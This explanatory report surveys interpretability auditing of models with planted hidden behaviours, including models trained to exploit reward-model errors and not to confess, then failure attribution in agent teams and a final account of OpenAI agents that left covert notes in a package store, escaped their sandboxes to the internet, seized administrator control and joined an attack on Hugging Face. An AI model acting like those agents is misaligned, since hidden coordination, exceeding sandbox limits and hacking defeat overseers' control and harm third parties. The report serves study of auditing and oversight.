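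The investigating agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the target's odd behaviour. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Noticing chocolate in every recipe was not enough. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the published game.

The researchers ran the agent with different combinations of tools. These tools let it talk to the target model, read the target's activations with a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, and search the target's training data. The researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the invented documents.

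| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Success rises from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Data from both stages | Success rises |
| Data from the first stage only | No benefit, because search alone works well |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

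In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and had the verbalizer explain activations throughout the reply. Some explanations described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The verbalizer helped the agent explain the odd habits it found, but did not help it find more of them.

Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with all the data mostly searched the second stage, apparently because they treated that stage as the likely source of misalignment. Agents with only the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the cause, the invented study, almost immediately.

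The result without training data is impressive but fragile, and even the best-equipped agents failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its own weights held traces of the invented documents. When it mentioned reward models, the information may have come partly from those traces and not only from the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, since the clue was correct, but it weakens the evidence that the text faithfully described the activation.

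The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. A verbalizer trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network produced explanations that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

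### No gain over reading the transcript

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Three of the four authors had also worked on the natural language autoencoder, and Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

The researchers first needed behaviours with known causes. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag surprising replies. An agent then made various edits to each prompt, collected 30 new replies for each edit and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

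In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a line of code that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma usually gave the upper limit as 9. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies instead of 26, so the names had caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. A second agent, the predictor, saw the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it had moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it had moved it by at most 15. Some predictors also had one of three tools for reading the target's activations, which they could use up to five times.

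The scores below are for 1,294 edits tested on Gemma. A score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that matters than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
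| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls did not help. Claude Fable 5 also tried to improve the instructions and settings in an overnight run, but that did not help either.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, so its overall accuracy changed little.

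In one case, a plausible explanation misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch usually set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When it worked without the explanations, the predictor noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

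The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In Denamganaï's test with the misleading hint, an activation oracle and a simpler method that converts an activation into likely next words did no better than the verbalizers at describing the hint's effect in usable words.

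Another approach is to ask the target to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and their predictions improved greatly. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the target's behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the target had special access to its own reasons.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies required different information from the explanations. In the auditing game, the important clue was an idea that did not appear in the conversation. For example, a request for an omelette recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so an explanation that mentions them stands out. In the prediction test, the predictor could already read the cause in the prompt. It needed to know whether that part of the prompt mattered, and the explanations rarely included this information.

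The agents also used the tools differently. An auditing agent could follow up a doubtful explanation by questioning the target further. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors run new prompts, because that would have revealed the answer. A tool that gives many false details may be useful if its user can check its suggestions and harmful otherwise.

Sheshadri and colleagues provide evidence that planted behaviour can be unusually easy to detect. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them, with ten guesses per run. They planted some behaviours with documents that described them and others with example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

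After the weaker training, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models trained with documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on those trained with conversations. After the stronger training, these tools lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on both kinds of model. The target in Anthropic's game had also learned from invented documents, so success in that game may not carry over to models that became misaligned in other ways. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders.

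The best tool had another model write many text openings for the target to continue, without reading the target's activations, and raised overall success from 35.5% to 58%. When agents had to write the openings themselves, they did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. Agents also sometimes failed to understand good evidence. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, agents asked general coding questions and did not discover that the target was cheating on coding tests.

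Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools contribute as a source of ideas. They told two older Claude models about the early Opus 4.6 model's unexpected replies in Russian and asked for possible causes. Without seeing any activations, the older models named mismatched training data among their first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. The researchers already knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have made it easier to guess. Still, if plausible causes are easy to list, the harder job is choosing between them, and the tools did not help with that.

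### When the human explanation is the answer key

Researchers can grade an agent's findings against a planted aim or a measured edit. For most of what happens inside a model, they have only other researchers' explanations for comparison. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those explanations are used as the answer key.

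Haklay and colleagues studied circuits, sets of components that together perform a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. In one well-known task, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component, described its role and then grouped components with similar roles. The researchers compared its answers with published analyses of six circuits.

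The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and one chance to answer. The researchers then found several reasons to distrust the comparison. One was that the published answers could be incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 new passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

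Opus 4.1's explanations could also match the published ones because it remembered them. When asked directly, it could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their published roles without running an experiment. For another circuit, it could guess something close to the published explanation. The problem was easy to miss because the model gave no sign of recognising the task while working on it, and its answers were imperfect and mostly didn't use the published terms.

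To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply when more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so it was not working from memory alone. Accuracy changed little at lower levels, perhaps because the agent remembered the answer or could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

### Grading by swapping parts

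Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads from and another that determines what information it passes on. For heads A and B, the researchers swap each set separately and calculate

distance(A, B) = ½ × (D₁ + D₂),

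where D₁ and D₂ measure how much the two swaps change the model's probabilities for the next token.

They then check whether the agent has grouped similar heads together. Let *a* be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3, the score is about 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads.

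| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random but usually worse than the published ones. Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the agent's best run easily beat the published groups, though its average score across runs was slightly negative. The measure can help a researcher choose between runs without an answer key. In four of the five tasks, groups that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published groups, but for Pythia-160M score and agreement were almost unrelated.

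The swap measure scores how an agent groups attention heads, but not how it describes the groups. If an agent sorted every head correctly but exchanged the descriptions of two groups, its score would not change. Private codes cause a similar problem for natural language autoencoders. The swap measure also applies only to attention heads, and a well-designed experiment does not in itself raise the score. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

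### Models built with a known answer

Another way to grade descriptions is to use models whose workings are known in advance. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. One network calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its first component marks each "x" and its second averages the marks, so an agent's description of either component can be judged right or wrong.

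The best agents correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks and put 79% of components in the right one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would put 44% of components in the right one. The agents' written descriptions of components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually began with sensible hypotheses and failed more often at testing them than at forming them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked without an error.

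These networks have two relevant components on average and at most ten, so success on them is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a model with hundreds of thousands of active neurons. Karvonen and colleagues' method works on ordinary models, but only when someone can test the proposed cause by changing the prompt. Auditors cannot easily use it to determine whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested, which is the sort of question they most want these tools to answer.

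## Finding which agent in a team caused a failure

When a team of AI agents fails, its developer has to find out which agent went wrong, and at what point, before asking why. The search usually starts with a trace of the steps the agents took. Engineers used traces to understand large websites long before anyone built teams of language models.

### Following one request through Google

In 2010 a single Google search could pass through thousands of machines and many services, including ones that checked spelling or chose advertisements. Different teams built these services and changed them from week to week. An engineer could see that a search was slow without knowing which services had handled it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso et al., 2010) reports that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about the cause.

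Their tracing system, Dapper, passes an identifier along with the request. Suppose server A receives a search and calls servers B and C, and C then calls D and E:

1. Dapper gives the search a trace identifier, a long number that is almost certainly unique.
2. Each call gets a "span", a record of one piece of work with its own identifier and its start and end times.
3. When C calls D, the call carries the trace identifier and the identifier of C's span. D's span lists C's span as its parent.
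4. Each machine saves its spans in a local file. Dapper later collects all the spans with the same trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

The tree shows an engineer how long each step took. The market-wide audit trail built after the 2010 crash links orders in a similar way. Google had the advantage that nearly all its programs called one another through the same software libraries, so fewer than 1,800 lines of core code could trace almost everything.

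Searches were 16.3% slower on average when Dapper recorded every one, so its first version recorded only about one request in 1,024. That was enough for a busy service, where a problem that occurs once will recur thousands of times. To protect privacy, Dapper recorded the name of each operation but not the data that passed through it.

Even a full trace may not show why a request was slow. The request may have waited behind others, which have their own traces. And if a server saves time by handling several requests in one operation, Dapper attributes all the work to just one of them.

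### Events with no definite order

The times in a trace come from different machines, whose clocks never agree exactly. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out how much of the order an investigator can establish without trusting any clock. One event "happened before" another only in these cases:

- Both occurred in the same process, in that order.
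- One was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. In the search example, A's call to C happened before D's work, but B's work and D's work are concurrent because no chain of messages leads from one to the other. The events therefore have only a partial order, meaning that some pairs have no definite sequence.

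Dapper's analysis tools use similar reasoning to correct for clock errors. If C's clock shows that it called D at 10 milliseconds and received the answer at 30, D must have done the work between those times, whatever D's clock shows.

In Lamport's scheme, "happened before" means that the earlier event could have affected the later one. Concurrent events could not have affected each other, so an investigator looking for causes often doesn't need to know their order. But this is true only if the record includes every channel between the processes. Two trading programs that never exchange messages can still affect each other through prices, and two AI agents can affect each other through a shared file. If the record omits the file, a cause and its effect will look concurrent.

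A log can also make the order of events seem more definite than it is. Lamport described a way to number events so that every cause has a lower number than its effects. Each process keeps a counter, attaches its value to every message, and moves the counter past any higher number it receives. Sorting by these numbers, with an arbitrary rule for ties, puts all the events in a single list. But many different lists fit the same events, so step 41 may not have happened before step 42.

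### Recording a team of agents

Developers now apply the same design to AI agents. They record each call to a language model as a step and link it to a task and an agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected such records without changing the agents. They placed a program between the agents and their language models to copy every request and response. The record of each step contains everything the agent received, what it wrote and, where available, the raw results from its tools. Chen and colleagues also kept each agent's instructions and the system's code.

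Dapper could leave out the data because an engineer can learn most of what a server was doing from the name of an operation, such as "check spelling". An agent's main operation is always to call a language model, so a developer has to read the text to learn what the agent was doing. Keeping only one request in 1,024 is also a poor choice for agents, because a developer often wants to explain a particular failure that may never recur in the same form.

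Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the agent that caused a failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a log lists actions in order of time but does not show how information moved between agents. For example, an agent may receive twenty messages and act on one, and the log does not show which. The log also omits each model's internal activations, and any reasoning that an agent wrote down may not reflect how it chose its action.

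### What builders want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and the other five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

They wanted different things from transparency. One wanted to know at every moment what information each agent had when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen". Others asked for an audit log of what each agent had fetched, why it had chosen a tool and how the agents had interacted. One imagined showing the agents' messages as a group chat, or as a flow diagram if the work followed a fixed process. Two cared more about telling users what a system cannot do. Another thought it was too early to offer users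 much transparency, and that developers needed it first.

The "catch-22" came from a participant who considered transparency essential for long-term trust but not the main concern of people deciding whether to adopt a system. These people first want proof that the system works, and they ask for transparency once they depend on it. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. That may be too late, because a log added after a failure can record the next failure but not the one that prompted it.

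Interviews with thirteen people at one organisation cannot show how common these views are. They also record what builders say they want, which may differ from what helps them find faults.

Even if every agent keeps a readable log, a reader might still be unable to follow what the team did. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, explain that no single log contains the full chain of reasoning. Suppose one agent's log records that it chose the cheapest supplier, another's that it approved a supplier within budget, and a third's that it placed an approved order. Each log makes sense on its own, but a reader has to combine all three to notice that no agent checked whether the supplier could deliver.

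An organisation that runs all the agents can at least make them keep compatible logs, but separate owners may not agree on what to record. This problem has mostly not arisen yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of a business, although coding tools already passed tasks to worker agents.

### The decisive error

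Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a team of agents to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly.

Let τ be a run in which one agent acts at a time, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep all the earlier steps, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

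Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

A decisive error is a step whose correction would turn failure into success. If a run contains several, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, and the answer to "who and when" is that step and the agent that took it.

Suppose a company asks three agents whether it can buy 30 desks for at most $7,000. The desks cost $240 each this year and delivery costs $300, so the total is $7,500 and the right answer is no.

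| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Opens last year's price list by mistake |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports $200 a desk and $300 for delivery |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 30 × $200 + $300 = $6,300 |
| 4 | Calculator | Reports that the order is within budget |
| 5 | Editor | Recommends the order and misspells the supplier's name |

The failure becomes visible at step 5, but the decisive error is at step 1. With the right price list, the searcher would have reported $240 a desk and the calculator would have found the order $500 over budget. Correcting the price at step 2 would also have prevented the failure, but step 1 is earlier. The calculator worked correctly with the figures it had. The misspelling is a mistake, but correcting it would not have changed the answer.

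Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the editor had been told to check all prices on the supplier's website, the run could still have succeeded until the editor failed to check. Chen and colleagues would therefore blame the editor at step 5, while Zhang and colleagues would still blame the searcher at step 1. A developer could reasonably fix either agent, but a program that scores well under one definition may score badly under the other.

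The word "inevitable" is also hard to apply, because Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires every possible continuation of the run to fail. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the editor might have noticed the old price even without instructions to check it. In practice, Chen and colleagues expect a later agent to catch an error only if that is its job, so their answer depends partly on how the developer assigned the roles.

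### Asking a language model to find the error

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer realistic questions. In 126 of these attempts, an algorithm had assembled the team for that particular question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with agents for tasks such as browsing the web.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had failed to find something online, they had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and discussed these cases until they agreed. The experts did not rerun the teams with corrections, so the labels are their judgments about which correction would have made each run succeed.

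Zhang and colleagues then had a language model look for the errors in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

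The table gives GPT-4o's results, averaged over both kinds of team and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it then found the exact step that caused the failure less often than random choice would. Reading one step at a time found that step more often, though a model that stops at the first mistake may stop at a harmless one. In binary search, errors accumulate. A log of 128 steps requires seven decisions, and a model that got each one right 75% of the time would find the step in only about 13% of cases.

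On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at identifying the right step was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results on Magentic-One by having the model choose an agent from the whole log and then examine only that agent's steps. This method found the right step 12.3% of the time but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve, but it would not help someone investigating a single incident.

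### Fuller records and better methods

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In the desk example, the log might show "$200 a desk" but not whether the searcher opened the wrong price list or misread the right one. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from its logs.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures of agent teams, with full inputs and working copies of the systems, so an investigator can rerun the systems. An AI agent, given the correct answer to each original task, searched the records for the cause of the failure.

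| What the investigating agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

The missing inputs mattered most for finding the step that caused the failure. This gives good support to the builder who wanted to know what information each agent had when it made a decision. The investigating agent did worse without the correct answer, and found the right step 28% of the time even with reruns.

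Reruns helped surprisingly little, given that they come closest to testing the definition directly. Chance is one possible reason. If a team would succeed on 40% of reruns without any correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction caused it. A better test would compare success rates over many reruns with and without the correction, as Karvonen and colleagues did with edited prompts.

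Early errors were especially hard to find, and most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occurred early. In its logs, the investigating agent located 52% of errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until something built on it fails many steps later.

Liao and colleagues try to solve this by working backwards from the symptom. Their method uses a language model to:

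1. Find the step at which the failure becomes visible.
2. Map which steps used information from earlier ones.
3. Follow those links back, then mark where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it.
4. Look separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt without making progress.
5. Choose up to four candidate steps and judge which correction would have prevented the failure.

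For the desks, the method would start at the recommendation and work back through the calculation to the price list. The calculator would count as having passed on the error, not having caused it.

On Who&When, the method found the right step in 50.0% of failures by the automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of Magentic-One's. The previous best figures were 45.6% and 29.3%. The improvement on Magentic-One is only two more correct answers, because the dataset has just 58 of its logs. The method also includes rules for dividing blame, for example between an agent that writes a plan and one that carries it out, so some of its success may come from matching the experts' conventions about blame. It did better with GPT-4o than with three newer open models, so using a newer language model does not automatically help.

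The highest scores come from a model trained for the task. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model found the right agent in 81.0% of failures and the right step in 63.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 54.3% and 32.7% on the same failures. These figures are not comparable with those for Who&When because they come from another benchmark, TracerTraj, in which some failures were created by deliberately inserting faults. Such faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as planted behaviours may be in auditing games. Even so, the best method chose the wrong step in more than a third of cases, so a developer could use it to decide where to look first but not to settle which agent was to blame.

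### When every agent could have intervened

Failure attribution assumes that an agent made a mistake, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that produced unsafe results even when agents kept to their assigned tasks. In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

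The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second experiment, on a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

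Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, or to fix it if they saw that it missed cases.

For example, suppose an agent working alone tests the finished program 90% of the time, but each agent in a team of nine independently has only a 10% chance of testing it. The chance that nobody tests the program is 10% for the single agent and 0.9⁹, or about 39%, for the team. If one team member is given the job and does it 90% of the time, while the other eight still have a 10% chance each, the team's figure falls to 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or about 4%.

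To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and note whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. After a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours, the difference was 0.039. The behaviours therefore account for

(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

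of the gap. This figure probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. Most of the reduction came from adjusting for attempts to fix the program, which are very close to the outcome itself. Sonnet 4.6 also knew how each run had ended before it read the transcripts, although its instructions told it to quote evidence and not to reason backwards from the result. For the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

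The researchers got better evidence by changing how the teams worked. In the sepsis experiment, they had the manager make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. This raised the average safety score by 0.264, though the benefit varied between models. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 0.318 and made it more reliable. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only with some models. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

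When such a team produces a program that misses most sepsis cases, the decisive step is hard to identify. If every coder did its part as instructed, the log may contain no mistaken action and so no decisive error. But any coder could have prevented the failure by testing the program and fixing it, so if failing to check counts as a mistake, nearly every step is decisive. Under the rule of choosing the earliest decisive step, the blame then falls on the manager, largely because it acted first.

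There may not be an earliest step. Zhang and colleagues assume in their definition that agents take turns, but the agents in these teams could work at the same time. If two coders ignored the same fault and no chain of messages connected their decisions, the decisions were concurrent in Lamport's sense, meaning that neither came before the other.

Chen and colleagues' definition makes it clearer which agent caused a failure if one agent had the job of checking. A safety lead who never tested the program missed the last assigned chance to prevent the failure, but in a team without a safety lead, no agent missed an assigned check. Naming a safety lead may therefore make failures easier to attribute as well as less common, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this.

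An investigator could divide the blame among the agents instead of assigning it to one. In a team of nine, the Shapley values behind SHAP would give each agent one ninth of the blame if any one of them could have prevented the failure and nothing else distinguished them. That may be fair, but it does not tell the developer what to change. Jiang and colleagues' general definition allows for several faulty agents and steps, but the expected answer in their main test is still one agent and one step. Reid and colleagues accept that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

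For the sepsis teams, the most useful explanation is probably how the manager divided the work. Srinivasan and colleagues could support this because they ran most arrangements about 30 times with each model and compared the results. The log of one failed run contains no such comparison, so to get one after a real incident, an investigator would have to rebuild the team and rerun it with the work divided differently.

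## The network of OpenAI agents that its developer did not see

A developer must know that its agents are working as a team before it can look for the one that caused the team to fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were working as a group, and the company's incident detection staff did not know. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and intended to keep it isolated from the others, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible.

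The agents wrote down much of their reasoning in plain English, so it was not especially hard to read. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the board. OpenAI had these words in its own records, but it had no view of the agents as a group and no reason to look for one.

Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July, including what the company's staff noticed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, mostly covers the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside METR's remit, so the evidence about what OpenAI could see, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

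### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package store that supplied copies of software without giving the agents direct internet access. Many agents used the same store with the same login.

On 12 May an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store that ended "upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The shared login let them write to the store without breaking in.

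By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store.

Every agent had a legitimate reason to contact the store, so a message to another agent looked much like a request for software. OpenAI had designed its tests as if the agents had no way to communicate, but they could do so through the store.

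### Five signals

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that its report mentions |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
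| 4–5 July | The store failed under heavy use, and responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control | Rebuilt the store, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the store's accounts | Stopped the tests and investigated |

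OpenAI gives few reasons for these decisions, so any explanation is partly inference. The alert of 27 June came from ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure what its models could do. Staff could easily have taken a hacking alert from this test as a sign that it was working. To see the danger, they had to notice that the agents were attacking OpenAI's own equipment as well as their assigned targets.

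In July the responders treated the problem as a product flaw. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. These repairs were sensible, but they did nothing about agents that had learned to look for one another. OpenAI admits in its report that the message board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Responders had identified a message board eight days before the July investigation, but that information did not reach the people who decided whether testing could resume.

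Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed had found a different way to leave notes in the rebuilt store, and agents were back on the internet.

The alert of 19 July also did not point to Hugging Face. It came from a separate attack on OpenAI's systems, which had played no part in the earlier break-in. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's store and an outside account that the agents had used. The two companies had to compare their records to tell that they were probably investigating the same incident. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

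OpenAI's general explanation is that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Security staff would handle a network scan, while the researchers who train an agent would handle its cheating on a task. Each group can deal with its own signal without anyone taking responsibility for the overall pattern, and the same diffusion of responsibility occurs in teams of agents.

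The training records contained a sixth signal that nobody had looked for. After the incident, OpenAI used AI to review the written reasoning from earlier training. In one run that helped produce the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this rise. OpenAI already monitored agents' written reasoning but had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs.

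### How the agents organised themselves

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. According to METR, about 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

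The next morning a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The successor decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on.

METR examined a random sample of 30 runs and found that 9 had received work that originated with this one coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Even 15% would be striking, because no person had given the coordinator any authority over other agents.

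The agents also developed rules for shared work. Each file or project could have an "owner" responsible for it. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, "STOP" to ask them to stop, and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent on the team looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto, and replaced the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent and agreed to leave the file alone.

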